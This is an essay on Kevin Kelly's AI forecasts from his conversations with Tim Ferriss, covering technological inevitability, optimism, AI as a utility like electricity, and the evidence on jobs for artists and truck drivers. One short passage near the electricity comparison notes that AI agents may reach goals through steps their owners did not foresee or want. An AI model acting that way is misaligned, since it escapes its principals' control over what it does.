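# Kevin Kelly on AI and the Direction of Technology in His Conversations with Tim Ferriss

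## Kelly, Ferriss and the view of technology behind their conversations

Kevin Kelly is an American technology writer and a founding editor of *Wired* magazine. He was a guest on *The Tim Ferriss Show*, a podcast of long interviews, in 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2023, where he told a general audience what he expects from artificial intelligence. He thinks that people will add AI to almost everything they make, that it will change the tasks people do more than it destroys their jobs, and that fear of an AI takeover is misplaced. These forecasts draw on a general view of technology that he developed in his books, mostly well before the public took much interest in AI.

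Kelly left college after a year and went to Asia as a photographer. He told Ferriss in *Kevin Kelly: Co-founder of Wired Magazine* that he took his first real job at 35, at the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and skills that its readers helped write. He helped launch *Wired* in 1993. His book *Out of Control* (1994) grew out of early conferences on complex systems, which the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico studies. Its thesis is that complicated machines and living things follow the same dynamics. *What Technology Wants* (2010) applies this idea to technology as a whole. The Carnegie Council, presenting his talk *What Technology Wants* (2010), summarized the book's claim that technology is a living, evolving organism with unconscious needs and tendencies of its own. *The Inevitable* (2016) describes twelve forces that Kelly expects to shape the coming decades. As of April 2023, he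 was also co-chair of the Long Now Foundation, which encourages very long-term thinking and is building a clock inside a mountain to tick for 10,000 years.

Tim Ferriss wrote *The 4-Hour Workweek* and uses his podcast to find out how people who excel in any field do what they do. He was reading old copies of the *Whole Earth Catalog* in his parents' shed long before he knew Kelly. Later he went to the first meeting of Quantified Self, a movement of people who measure their own bodies and habits. Kelly and Gary Wolf held it in Kelly's studio, with 25 people present. Ferriss and Kelly are friends, and Ferriss mostly asks for definitions and examples rather than challenging Kelly. He did push back on optimism in 2023, though, and told Kelly that he sometimes does.

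### The four appearances

The first conversation ran so long that Ferriss published it in three parts in August 2014, as episodes 25 to 27 (numbered 26 to 28 in the transcript). Most of it concerns Kelly's life, including cheap travel, writing, religion and his visits to the Amish. AI comes up only in passing. Kelly was finishing a graphic novel about angels and robots, and said one idea behind it was that people who make robots will have to train them to be ethical. Later he predicted that the world's population would fall steeply over the next hundred years. Ferriss suggested possible causes, including AI and "the rise of the machines", but Kelly said the cause was falling birth rates.

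In episode 96, from August 2015, Kelly answered submitted questions. The show notes, which Ferriss published as *Kevin Kelly on Artificial Intelligence and Designer Babies*, list seventeen of them with timings. Despite the title, only one is plainly about AI. Kelly was asked whether and when the singularity will happen, meaning a point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. The question and answer together take 25 seconds. In a comment under the notes, a listener praised Kelly for connecting AI with electricity and the internet, so AI did come up in at least one other answer.

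Episode 164 followed in June 2016, when *The Inevitable* came out. Kelly came to Ferriss's house, and they recorded themselves catching up instead of doing the interview they had planned. Introducing *Kevin Kelly: AI, Virtual Reality, and The Inevitable*, Ferriss calls the conversation about as close as he gets to banter over drinks. AI takes up roughly a seventh of it, in two stretches between talk of China, email and virtual reality. Some of Kelly's best-known remarks on AI are therefore quick replies to a friend, and his books are more likely to contain the careful version of a point.

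By episode 669, in April 2023, ChatGPT had been public for some months and the conversation had shifted toward AI. The episode was prompted by a book of maxims, but AI takes up about a quarter of the transcript, which Ferriss published as *Kevin Kelly — Excellent Advice for Living*. Kelly also gave his full argument for optimism in the episode, before the discussion of AI.

### What Kelly means by "inevitable"

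The title of Kelly's 2016 book, *The Inevitable*, sounds more deterministic than he intends. He told Ferriss that the book deals with broad trends, mostly digital, that will come over the next 20 to 30 years whether people want them or not. AI and virtual reality were coming, he said, but how each would arrive, who would own it and how its makers would structure it were neither inevitable nor predictable. He added that these specifics "make a lot of difference to us".

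Kelly's remarks on driverless cars illustrate this distinction. He assumed the cars would spread and would kill some people, though far fewer than the million a year who die in accidents with human drivers. But their spread does not determine whether a car should favour its passenger or a pedestrian when it cannot spare both. A programmer has to decide that beforehand. Kelly wanted people to think about such drawbacks as part of what he calls techno-literacy, a general understanding of how technology behaves. He said the drawbacks are real but should not put anyone off using the technology.

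Critics had already accused Kelly of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Reviewers of *What Technology Wants* disagreed about how far the charge holds. *Technophilia's Big Tent*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reads the book as a plea for "nuanced optimism" and notes that Kelly rejects vulgar determinism. A harsher review in American Scientist (2011) objects that historians of technology would say almost unanimously that a tool wants nothing and lies inert until people decide whether and how to use it. The reviewer also thinks it dangerous to teach that technology forces progress on us, because regulation and oversight would then have little point.

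Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, made the most detailed attack in The New Republic's *A Severe Maverick Complex* (2011). Kelly calls the whole of technology "the technium" and describes it as a system that reinforces itself and moves, as he believes evolution does, towards complexity and diversity. Morozov replies that technologies usually succeed for more mundane reasons. The QWERTY keyboard beat the Dvorak layout, which Morozov considers faster and more accurate, because QWERTY reached the market first and had more influential backers. Treating survival as a sign of fitness overlooks the influence of those backers. Kelly had also written that we can adjust our legal, political and economic assumptions to "the ordained trajectories ahead". Morozov asks whether Facebook's attempt to redefine privacy was such a trajectory or a corporation's attempt to maximise its profit. He asks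 the same about the children who mine cobalt for phone batteries in Congo and Zambia. In his view, Kelly restates questions about power as questions about technology, and so leaves out the firms responsible.

Morozov ended by suggesting that Kelly had written the book to sell advice to companies. Kelly replied that he had given about a hundred talks and taken no money for any of them (quoted by The Dish in *Ruined By A Cheap Shot*, 2011). His reply answers the insult but doesn't address the argument about Facebook.

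Kelly's 2016 distinction between broad trends and their particulars answers Morozov better, although Kelly was not replying to him. If ownership and structure are open to choice, then so is what Facebook does with privacy, and a legislature may forbid it without opposing anything inevitable. But Kelly does not supply a test for telling a broad trend from one of its particulars, and a company will naturally present its own product as the trend.

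Ownership may also be less open to choice than he suggests. In the same conversation he explained network effects, in which the biggest service becomes the best and so grows bigger still. He said that they leave a field with one or two dominant players, and that AI would be such a field. He later said that nobody had a monopoly on AI yet and that China, Europe and Japan were all likely to compete. Still, if he is right about network effects, the public can choose who owns a technology mainly while it is young, or must regain that choice later through law.

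Kelly's best illustration of choice within an inevitable trend is his description, in the 2014 conversation, of how the Amish decide about new devices. The Amish do use some machines. Many of their farms have no mains electricity but run a diesel generator to compress air, which powers the sewing machine and the washing machine. When something new appears, such as the mobile phone, an eager member asks the bishop for permission to try it. The others watch how it affects his family and neighbours, and he must be ready to give it up whenever they say so. They judge the device by whether it strengthens the local community and whether it helps parents eat every meal with their children. Kelly told Ferriss that everyone else picks up one gadget after another without any theory of why.

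The Amish did not stop the mobile phone from spreading across America, which illustrates Kelly's point about trends. They could still decide its place in their own lives, because they had agreed on what they valued before it arrived. Morozov complains that Kelly's theory has no room for such values. This is a fair criticism of much of the book as Morozov describes it, but it is less fair to Kelly himself, because he admires the Amish for judging technology by values they already share.

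Kelly moves quickly from predicting change to welcoming it. At the end of the 2016 conversation, he described the trends in his book as things people cannot ignore and "really should be embracing". But a person could accept the forecast and still dread it. To justify welcoming the trends, Kelly needs a reason to think that technology does more good than harm, and he gave his reasons in 2023.

### The argument for optimism

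Kelly admits to a sunny temperament but says he has deliberately made himself more optimistic than he naturally is. He argues that a complicated thing can fail in many more ways than it can work, so it will probably fail, and people are very unlikely to make a good one by accident. Somebody must first imagine it and believe that it is possible, which is harder than imagining how it might collapse. Kelly calls this optimism and concludes that optimists shape the future. He says we owe most of what we have now to people who believed they could make it.

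This is a good argument for trying but a weaker one for expecting success, because the evidence consists of things that worked. Optimists also built many things that failed and that nobody uses today.

Kelly bases this expectation on history. When Ferriss asked what he meant by progress, Kelly said that the world is, on average, a better place to live than it has ever been. In a test he credits to Barack Obama, you choose the period in which you will be born, but everything else, including your sex and wealth, is left to chance. Kelly thinks nobody would pick a time more than about fifty years ago. He granted that progress could stop tomorrow, but said it probably won't because the conditions that produced it are still in place.

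Ferriss then found a difficulty in Kelly's own forecasts. Kelly had bet publicly in 2003 that the world's population in 2060 would be no larger than it was then, after a peak and a rapid decline. He had also just told Ferriss that living standards have only ever risen while population was rising, and that nobody knows whether one causes the other. Ferriss asked whether a shrinking world might therefore go backwards, and Kelly called it exactly the right question. He answered that growth can mean better things instead of more things, such as the same number of bottles of better wine, or a refrigerator that uses less power. Economies would need new measures to register such growth. He was hopeful that people could make the change, but said that it was "not inevitable". This is a real concession, because the argument from history depends on the conditions behind past progress lasting, and by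 Kelly's own account one of them, a growing population, is about to end.

Kelly thinks progress consists of choice, a view he came to through a bus trip in northern Afghanistan. In 1975 he paid $20 for a ride to a town that was only a name on a poor map. Perhaps a hundred thousand people lived there without electricity, and a man went round at night lighting kerosene street lamps. There were no signs and very little metal, and Kelly speaks of child brides and of people who were "basically slaves". A boy would become a farmer or possibly a blacksmith, and a girl would become a wife and mother. Someone who took the bus the other way would end up in a grimy slum, but would have some say for the first time in what to do with their life. Kelly acknowledges that the town had strong families, a firm identity and a great deal of mutual support, but its people had no options, which he thinks are what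 technology ultimately gives us.

Morozov had attacked this idea too, twelve years earlier. He pointed out that mobile phones in Kenya allow policemen to take bribes in virtual currency, which anti-corruption officials find harder to trace. The policemen have more choices, but the country is no better for it, so it matters whose options are growing and what they are for. Kelly came nearest to addressing this at the end of the 2023 conversation, when he told Ferriss why he favours technology. He said that everyone has a mixture of talents and needs outside tools to express them, so he wants the world to hold as many tools as possible, including clean water and schooling. This gives a reason for valuing choice and would rule out counting the policemen's new convenience as progress, but it does not settle what to do when one person's tool harms another.

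Kelly thinks technology needs some restraint, and he compares it to a car, which needs brakes if anyone is to steer it. But he says the engine matters more and too much braking brings stagnation, so he puts his own effort into the engine. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the 2010 book had already argued that a society that tries to avoid every bad result will also block solutions. Later in the 2023 conversation, Kelly returned to the car while talking about chatbots. He said that people discover what a technology can do, and what harm it does, by using it, and that those who ban it lose the chance to steer. This argument has force against outright bans but less against milder restraints such as the Amish trial of the mobile phone, in which people learn from use and keep the power to stop.

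Ferriss's main objection was to the word "optimism." He distinguished active optimism, the belief that we can make things turn out well, from passive optimism, the belief that they will turn out well, so we needn't act. His example of the passive kind was people who say that if the planet warms enough, somebody will have the technology to deal with it, just as higher oil prices made fracking profitable when people had expected the oil to run out. Kelly called the distinction brilliant. His own argument from improbability supports only the active kind, because good complicated things do not happen by themselves.

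Kelly would not give up passive optimism altogether, however, because nobody can be active about everything. He gave the example of an asteroid striking the Earth, which would be a catastrophe but is so improbable that it should not affect national policy from year to year. A small group of people tracks asteroids, and a spacecraft had recently hit one and deflected it. Kelly said he can be passive about the danger because others are active, and he agreed when Ferriss added that he also knows they are active. On this account, passive optimism is reasonable about a remote danger that competent people are known to be working on. This does not cover global warming, the case Ferriss had raised, because global warming is not a remote possibility, even if other people are known to be working on it.

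## Kelly's claim that AI will be added to everything

When Ferriss asked in 2016 what excited him most, Kelly named Asia in his private life and AI in his work. To explain how disruptive he expected AI to be, he compared it with the industrial revolution. Farming societies ran on the muscles of people and animals. Then people learned to make artificial power from steam, electricity and petrol, and came to depend on it for almost everything. As an example, Kelly said it would be insane to try to build Ferriss's house by hand.

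Farmers electrified things they already owned, such as hand pumps. Kelly thinks people are beginning to add machine intelligence to existing things in the same way, which he calls "cognifying" them, and that they will do this to everything they once electrified. He included inert objects such as doors and chairs. People used to laugh at the idea of a computer in a door, he said, but every hotel door now has one in its card reader.

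Kelly expected that a person with a problem to solve would soon have something like 250 minds to work on it, just as a driver with a 240-horsepower engine has the power of 240 horses. People would buy these minds from the cloud, much as they buy electricity from a power station, and would not need to build their own. Ferriss suggested Amazon's cloud computing business as the model, and Kelly agreed.

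Kelly calls what they would be buying "artificial smartness", by which he means a specific, narrow ability that works by brute force and does not resemble human intelligence. A calculator, for example, is smarter than its owner at arithmetic, and people don't find this alarming. Kelly thinks the reason to make such machines is that they don't think like humans. A machine that drives a car does nothing else, while a human driver may be wondering whether the stove is still on. Kelly had made the same point a year earlier in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), where he wrote that the most important thing about thinking machines is that they will think differently from us.

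### Where the argument came from

Kelly had made the comparison with electricity several years earlier. In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly (2010) wrote that a very small amount of real intelligence would make any existing process much more effective, and that people could put it wherever they now put electricity. He also expected them to waste a good deal of it on silly things, as they had with earlier kinds of power.

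In 2014 Kelly made the argument at length in an article for *Wired*. He wrote in *How to Use Artificial Intelligence*, a note on his website, that the magazine cut his draft in half but kept his main points. He argued that we should call the technology "artificial smartness" because we don't want it to be conscious. He predicted that customers would buy as much IQ as they need, on demand, and that there would be only two or three major providers. The article also gave startup founders a formula: "Take X and add AI."

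Both the article and the "Cognifying" chapter of *The Inevitable* explain why AI had begun to work after sixty years of trying. Kelly (2016), in *Wired Magazine Co-Founder Talks Major Artificial Intelligence Breakthroughs*, an extract from the chapter, starts with chips. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, must do many calculations at once, and an ordinary processor did them one at a time. Video games also required many calculations at once, so manufacturers designed graphics chips for them, which were cheap by 2005. In 2009 Andrew Ng and a team at Stanford realized that these chips could run neural networks. For a network with 100 million adjustable connections, a cluster of graphics chips did in a day the calculations that had taken ordinary processors several weeks.

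The chapter next discusses data. A child needs about a dozen examples to tell cats from dogs, but a program needs vastly more, and by then they were available on the internet. Finally, researchers had learned to stack neural networks in layers. Recognizing a face may take 15 layers, where one picks out an eye, the next finds a pair of eyes, and a later one relates them to a nose. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, found a way to optimize each layer so that the whole stack learned faster. Kelly concluded that AI would keep improving as long as chips, data and algorithms did. He was right, and much of the progress since has come from spending more on all three.

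### What sixty cents buys

To support the comparison, Kelly told Ferriss that Google was already selling AI for 60 cents per thousand queries. He said this AI would describe what was going on in a picture and answer questions about it, such as what a person was wearing or the colour of a hat.

Kelly quoted the price of Google's cheapest image service for an ability that Google was not yet selling. *Google Cloud Vision API enters Beta, open to all to try!* (Ramanathan, 2016) listed a rate of $0.60 per thousand images for reading text. Naming the objects in a picture, such as a sports car or sushi, cost at least $2 per thousand. 9to5Google reported that these were bulk rates for customers who sent more than five million images. The service could also identify logos, emotions and the dominant colour of an image, but Google did not advertise any way of asking it a question.

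Ten years later his description is almost exactly right. Google now charges by the token, a small unit of text or image data. An image uses 1,120 tokens at the default setting and 280 at the lowest, according to *Media resolution*, Google's guide for programmers. In August 2026 Google charged $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, its model for cheap, high-volume work. An image at the default setting therefore costs $0.000336. A reply of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, adds $0.00025, for a total of $0.000586.

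| Service | What the customer gets | Price per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision, 2016, bulk rate | the text in the image | $0.60 |
| Google Cloud Vision, 2016, bulk rate | names of objects | $2.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 2026, low detail | a 100-token description or answer | $0.33 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 2026, default detail | a 100-token description or answer | $0.59 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 2026, default detail | a 100-token description or answer | $2.43 |

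The 2026 figures leave out the cost of the question, which adds less than a cent per thousand images. They also leave out any reasoning the model does before it replies. Google bills for this reasoning, and 1,000 tokens of it per image would add $2.50 to the Flash-Lite price. But for a simple description, a customer can now get what Kelly described at the price he gave.

Kelly's forecast that people would buy AI like electricity has also come true in some detail. Google meters the use of its models, gives a 50 per cent discount on work that can wait, and charges 80 per cent more for priority. Electricity companies have long charged less at night for similar reasons.

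However, low prices do not mean that everything will be cognified. The computer in a hotel door only checks the code on a card, so Kelly's example shows the spread of computers rather than of intelligence. After more than a century of electricity, most doors and chairs still have no motor, because few people would benefit from one. If AI spreads as electricity did, many objects will stay as they are.

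### Translation, conversation and invisible AI

When Ferriss asked what the first big successes of AI would be, Kelly first named a device in the ear that would hear Chinese and whisper English. He expected it in "five years or so", or about 2021. Google released earphones in 2017 that did this clumsily with the help of a phone. Apple added live translation to its AirPods in September 2025, and by 2026 Google was selling programmers a speech translation model for more than 70 languages at about $2.20 an hour. Kelly was right about the device, but some years too early if he meant one that people would use routinely. He also spoke of "perfect translation", which nobody had achieved by 2021.

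He then predicted that people would refuse to call it AI. They use the term only for what computers cannot yet do, he said, and once a computer can play chess or drive a car, they call it machine learning, or just a computer. This described the past well but was a poor forecast, because since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies have been eager to call their products AI, even some that contain little of it. In 2023 Kelly made a longer-term version of the prediction, telling Ferriss that in 30 years we won't regard the current version as AI.

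Kelly's related claim, that most AI will work out of sight, has held up better. In 2023 he said it would run offices and infrastructure in the background, like plumbing, and that a technology has succeeded when people find it boring. Ferriss gave the example of electric light, which nobody marvels at anymore. A company that buys a model from Google can build it into its own service without its customers having to know. But the chatbots that made AI famous are visible, and people choose to spend time with them.

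Kelly foresaw this too, at least in part. In 2016 he said that conversation would be the main way of using AI "for a very long time". The obvious example then was Amazon's Echo, a speaker that takes spoken commands. This is probably his best forecast from that interview, because people now ask chatbots in ordinary language for things that once required a programmer or a specialized tool.

By 2023 Kelly thought the main change in AI was the conversational interface. He told Ferriss that AI's capabilities had been around for at least a decade, and that chatbots had suddenly made them accessible. He compared this with the early internet, which he had used for about ten years before most people took it seriously. Then the web added pictures, and before long he saw a web address on a petrol pump. He expected the same to happen with AI, and updated his old formula: take X and add a language interface.

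Kelly is partly right about the interface. OpenAI had let programmers use its language models since 2020, but the public took little notice until people could chat with one. But he underrates how much the models had improved, because a better interface to older systems would not have produced a chatbot. No program in 2013 could have written the first drafts he was getting from ChatGPT, and Google's image service of 2016 named objects but did not discuss them.

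Kelly also said in 2023 that AI overall was "underhyped", although he thought people were overestimating some of its short-term effects. Ferriss asked what people were failing to appreciate, and Kelly answered with the story about the internet. More than a billion people now use AI, so he was right to expect it to spread quickly. He was less sure that it would improve. In one of his scenarios, AI would become far more common without getting much better, as had happened with virtual reality, where headsets were a million times cheaper than in the late 1980s but gave about the same experience. By contrast, AI has become far better at describing images, while the price of describing one is close to the 60 cents Kelly quoted in 2016.

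### How many companies will supply it

In 2014, Kelly expected network effects to leave AI with two or three suppliers, and by 2016 he expected only one or two. The 2014 article explains that an AI gets smarter as more people use it, which then attracts more users.

In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the figure from 2014 is about right. Kelly's explanation has held up less well. If use made an AI smarter in the way he described, the leaders would keep pulling further ahead. But the best open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are only months behind, and they come from Chinese companies that lacked the leaders' advantage in users.

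The three ingredients in Kelly's own book suggest why. A rival with enough money can buy chips, read the published research and collect much of the same text from the web before it has any customers. The expense limits the number of leading companies without securing the lead for any of them. User data does give established companies some advantage. Google uses what people submit to its free service to improve its products, but not what its paying customers submit. So far, this advantage has not been enough to shut out competitors.

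Kelly has since put more emphasis on the variety of AIs. *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025) is a memo he wrote in November 2024 and later published on his website, The Technium. In it he insists on speaking of AIs in the plural and says that no single AI runs the world. Language models trained on slightly different texts give different answers, and the models that drive cars are a different kind of AI. This variety fits the market of 2026 better than a duopoly does. It also weakens the comparison with a power station, because a customer who changes AI supplier gets different answers, whereas electricity is the same whoever generates it.

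### How far AI resembles electricity

Kelly was still comparing AI to electricity in April 2025, when he discussed what the history of electricity can teach us about AI in an interview with Every, *How to Predict the Future Like Kevin Kelly*. That history supports his claim that AI will be added to everything, though it suggests this will happen slowly. He told Ferriss that farmers were electrifying their pumps 150 years ago, which would be 1866, but Thomas Edison did not open his first power station in New York until 1882. In the mid-1930s, only about one American farm in ten had mains electricity.

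Factories were slow to benefit from electricity for a different reason, which was that they had to be reorganized to use it well. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses this example, drawing on the work of the economic historian Paul David. For nearly forty years after Edison's power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. They gained much more when they rebuilt the factory around electric power, arranged the machines in the order of the work, and retrained their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to depend in the same way on how fast organizations change, and not only on how fast the models improve. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5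 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

This is good evidence for the electricity analogy, but it counts against Kelly's formula. "Take X and add AI" describes the factory owner who replaces the engine without changing the rest of the factory. If the comparison holds, most of the benefit will come later, from people who redesign X.

Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent also works out for itself how to reach the goal it is given, including through steps its owner did not foresee or want. And AI helps to build better AI, since it already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The past spread of electricity is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will improve.

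Kapoor and Narayanan have an answer to this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. They accepted that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep growing quickly, and they took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argued that people and organizations would still set the pace of AI's effects. Their argument is persuasive for hospitals or schools, which have to change their routines before they gain much, but less so for an AI company using its own models or a criminal using a stolen one, since neither has to wait for anybody else to reorganize.

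Kelly's comparison of AI to electricity was less reassuring in 2010. He was then describing a "synthetic mind that learns and improves itself", which he thought would disrupt our lives hundreds of times more than electrification had. By 2016, when he spoke to Ferriss, he was describing narrow tools that customers would rent by the thousand queries. The comparison is useful for understanding how people buy and use such tools, but much less so for understanding a mind that improves itself.

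## Whether AI takes jobs or only tasks

In 2016, while answering a question about machines that escape human control, Kelly told Ferriss that automation would eliminate many jobs but create more than it destroyed. He expected machines to take over work measured by productivity or efficiency, in banks and offices as well as factories. People would keep work that is inefficient by nature, such as science, in which someone who makes no mistakes learns nothing. Their work would also include asking questions, inventing things, and giving other people attention and experiences.

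Kelly's evidence was that almost everything was getting cheaper except experiences, such as concerts, travel, weddings, personal coaching and nursing care. Economists can explain much of this without assuming that people value experiences more than before. A nurse can't sit with more patients at once than a nurse could fifty years ago, but a hospital must still match what she could earn elsewhere, so the price of her time rises with everybody's wages. Rising prices therefore show that machines have not made nursing cheaper, but not that nursing could employ everyone whom machines displace.

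The economist Alex Imas makes a stronger case for Kelly's view. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he expects rapid growth in a "relational sector", where people work with other people instead of with computers. Espresso machines are now common at home, yet there are more coffee shops and baristas than ever, because customers want the experience as well as the coffee. Fortune (2016) made a similar prediction in the month of Kelly's interview, saying that people would always keep the work that buyers want a human to do. That preference protects a barista or a portrait painter better than a label designer, since few shoppers care who designed a label.

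The argument also leaves out pay. An economy can create more jobs than it destroys and still leave many of the people who have to switch poorer. By 2024 the most common occupation in the United States was home health and personal care aide, which is close to what Kelly had in mind. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 4 million of these aides, with median pay of roughly $35,000 a year, compared with about $57,000 for heavy truck drivers.

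Creativity has turned out to be less safe than Kelly expected in 2016. In 2023 he told Peter and Riemer, in *Generative AI and life advice for the future with Kevin Kelly*, that AIs are very good at combining two unrelated subjects, such as wood and dancing, which he said is almost some people's definition of creativity.

### The forecast about truck drivers

Kelly's most specific forecast about jobs was that within 20 years, or by 2036, at least half of truck drivers would no longer drive trucks. He thought this was especially likely for long-haul drivers. He also told Ferriss, wrongly, that truck driving was the most common occupation in the United States. In 2016 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 4.5 million retail salespeople and 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers. Even Fortune's higher figure of 3.5 million truck drivers is below the number of salespeople.

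Driverless trucks arrived about halfway through Kelly's 20 years. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. A few weeks later it put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer. It later added routes further west and aimed to have about 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. Even if each truck replaced three drivers, that would be about 600 jobs. The number of heavy-truck drivers had grown to just over 2 million by 2024. Kelly's forecast could still come true, but nearly all of the change would have to happen in the next ten years.

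Right after making this forecast, Kelly said he liked to think of automation as taking away tasks. Trucking doesn't fit that idea well. Drivers also check loads and deal with customers, but driving takes up most of their day, and few companies would keep paying them for the rest. Kelly himself said half of them "won't have jobs".

### Ferriss's challenge over artists

By 2023 Kelly was making a much bolder claim, that "not a single human artist will lose their job" because of generative AI. He had written this in a November 2022 *Wired* article, after spending six months creating thousands of images with AI. That month, in KERA's radio interview *Why AI won't put artists out of work* (2022), he urged artists to embrace the new image generators. Ferriss read part of the *Wired* article aloud to Kelly. Ferriss completely agreed that generative AI would change how people design almost everything,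 but he wished Kelly had left out the claim about jobs.

Ferriss, who hires many contractors, expected AI to replace some of the artists among them within a few years. He said those who learned the new tools or found a niche would get other work, but they would still have lost a job. Kelly replied that the disagreement might be partly semantic. He argued that most jobs are bundles of different tasks, and that when AI takes over some of them, the job changes to include others.

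Kelly then widened the claim to every field. He didn't think AI had yet cost anybody a job, and he called much of the fear "third-person worry", meaning that people consider their own job safe but can imagine somebody else losing theirs. He was still waiting to hear from a real, named person who had lost a job to AI, and said he might offer a $200 bounty for one. Ferriss asked why Kelly would make such an absolute bet, said he would take the other side, and joked that he could collect by firing somebody. Kelly said Ferriss would have to replace that person with AI, and doubted that anyone could do so yet.

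Ferriss then raised the example of designing logos all day, a job that seems to consist of a single task. Kelly had tried AI logo generators and found them amazing, but he said AI gives everyone a "universal personal intern", whose work is useful but embarrassing to release without improvement. An artist would become more like a film director or conductor, asking the interns for many possibilities, then selecting and polishing the best. Kelly worked this way himself, often spending half an hour or more on one AI image, almost as long as he had spent drawing one on his iPad.

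Ferriss was "not totally convinced". He thought that in a design studio with 30 employees, some of them junior, some of the rank and file would need to find new jobs. Kelly did not respond to the point about junior staff, but argued that most AI images fill spaces where there had been no picture. His assistant had written down her dreams for years and now illustrated them, and he made pictures for slides that used to have none. He estimated that image generators produced about 30 million new images a day, and guessed that 95 to 98 per cent of them were seen only by the person who had asked for them.

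This is a good reason not to count every AI image as a lost commission, since nobody would have paid an artist to draw the assistant's dreams. But by Kelly's figures, the other 2 to 5 per cent amount to 600,000 to 1.5 million images a day. He had no estimate of how many of those replaced paid work, but even a small share would hurt illustrators.

Kelly also compared AI art to photography, which painters in the 1800s dismissed as pushing a button. Photography became a skilled profession, but it also destroyed most of the trade in miniature portraits, and a painter of miniatures could not count on becoming a photographer.

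### When lost tasks become lost jobs

The disagreement is about what happens to the time that AI saves. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) contrasts telephone switchboard operators, whom machines replaced outright, with an editor whose job survived the internet. The editor no longer has to walk to the library to look up cited articles, and spends the time saved on more and better editing, which includes checking many more of those articles.

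Suppose that AI takes over a third of the work in every logo at Ferriss's studio of 30. If demand stays fixed, the studio needs only 20 people, so ten lose their jobs even though AI cannot do anyone's whole job. If customers order 50% more logos, the studio needs 20 × 1.5 = 30 people, and nobody has to leave.

More generally, if AI takes over a share *s* of the work, demand must grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep everyone employed. That is 50 per cent when AI does a third of the work, 100 per cent when it does half, and 400 per cent when it does four fifths, so Kelly's claim becomes harder to sustain as AI improves. If the price of a logo falls in proportion to the labour it requires, a studio that cuts both by a third must sell 50 per cent more logos to earn the same revenue. It keeps all its staff only if customers spend as much on logos in total as before.

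A stable total can also hide losses. Suppose 12 of the 30 are juniors and AI takes over only work they used to do, as Kelly's comparison with interns would suggest.

| | Juniors | Seniors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| With AI, demand fixed | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| With AI, demand up by half | 3 | 27 | 30 |

In the last row, the studio employs as many people as before, but it has three junior jobs instead of 12, and nine more senior ones. A junior cannot move straight into a senior job, and a studio that trains only three juniors will eventually struggle to find 27 seniors.

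### What has happened to workers

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI can do, and tracked employment in each age group from before ChatGPT's release until July 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. This comparison accounts for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a bad year. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do the work for them rather than to help them do it.

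This is the pattern in the last row of the table, but other causes may have contributed. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same firm removes only part of these effects, because a firm short of money may stop hiring junior programmers first.

Broader studies have found much less. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only a little faster than it had in the early years of the internet, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records of their pay and hours. It ruled out average effects larger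 than about 1 per cent on either pay or hours up to 2024. Users saved around 3 per cent of their time, and some workers had new tasks, such as checking what AI had produced.

The Danish results are the best support for Kelly's claim that jobs change rather than disappear. They are compatible with the American payroll study, because people just starting work are a small part of the labour force and hardly affect an average. All three studies stop too early to measure the more capable AI agents of 2026.

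Kelly also told Ferriss that people were overestimating the danger of vast unemployment, and he ruled it out for "the next couple of years". He was right, as the American unemployment rate stayed below 5 per cent through 2025 even though AI spread quickly through workplaces. In Conversable Economist's *AI and Jobs* (2026), the labour economist David Autor estimates that at least half of workers use AI at work, some without their employer's knowledge.

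The evidence on freelancers, who include many illustrators, is worse for Kelly. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied more than a million job advertisements on a large freelance platform. After image generators appeared, advertisements for image creation fell by 17 per cent compared with those for manual work. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed freelancers on Upwork and found that those who sold design and image editing lost about 9 per cent of their monthly earnings. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26 per cent of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Members with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but the platform studies do not have that weakness.

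### Names for the bounty

Olivia Lipkin, 25, fits Kelly's request for a name. In April 2023, the month the episode came out, a San Francisco technology start-up dismissed her, its only writer, when too few of her tasks remained. She told The Washington Post that her assignments had dwindled after ChatGPT appeared, and that she later found managers writing that using ChatGPT was cheaper than paying a writer.

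The same month, Xu Yingying, an illustrator at a Chinese video game art studio, told the magazine Rest of World that five of the studio's 15 character designers had lost their jobs that year. She thought image generators were part of the reason. If so, artists were already losing jobs to AI when Ferriss raised the matter.

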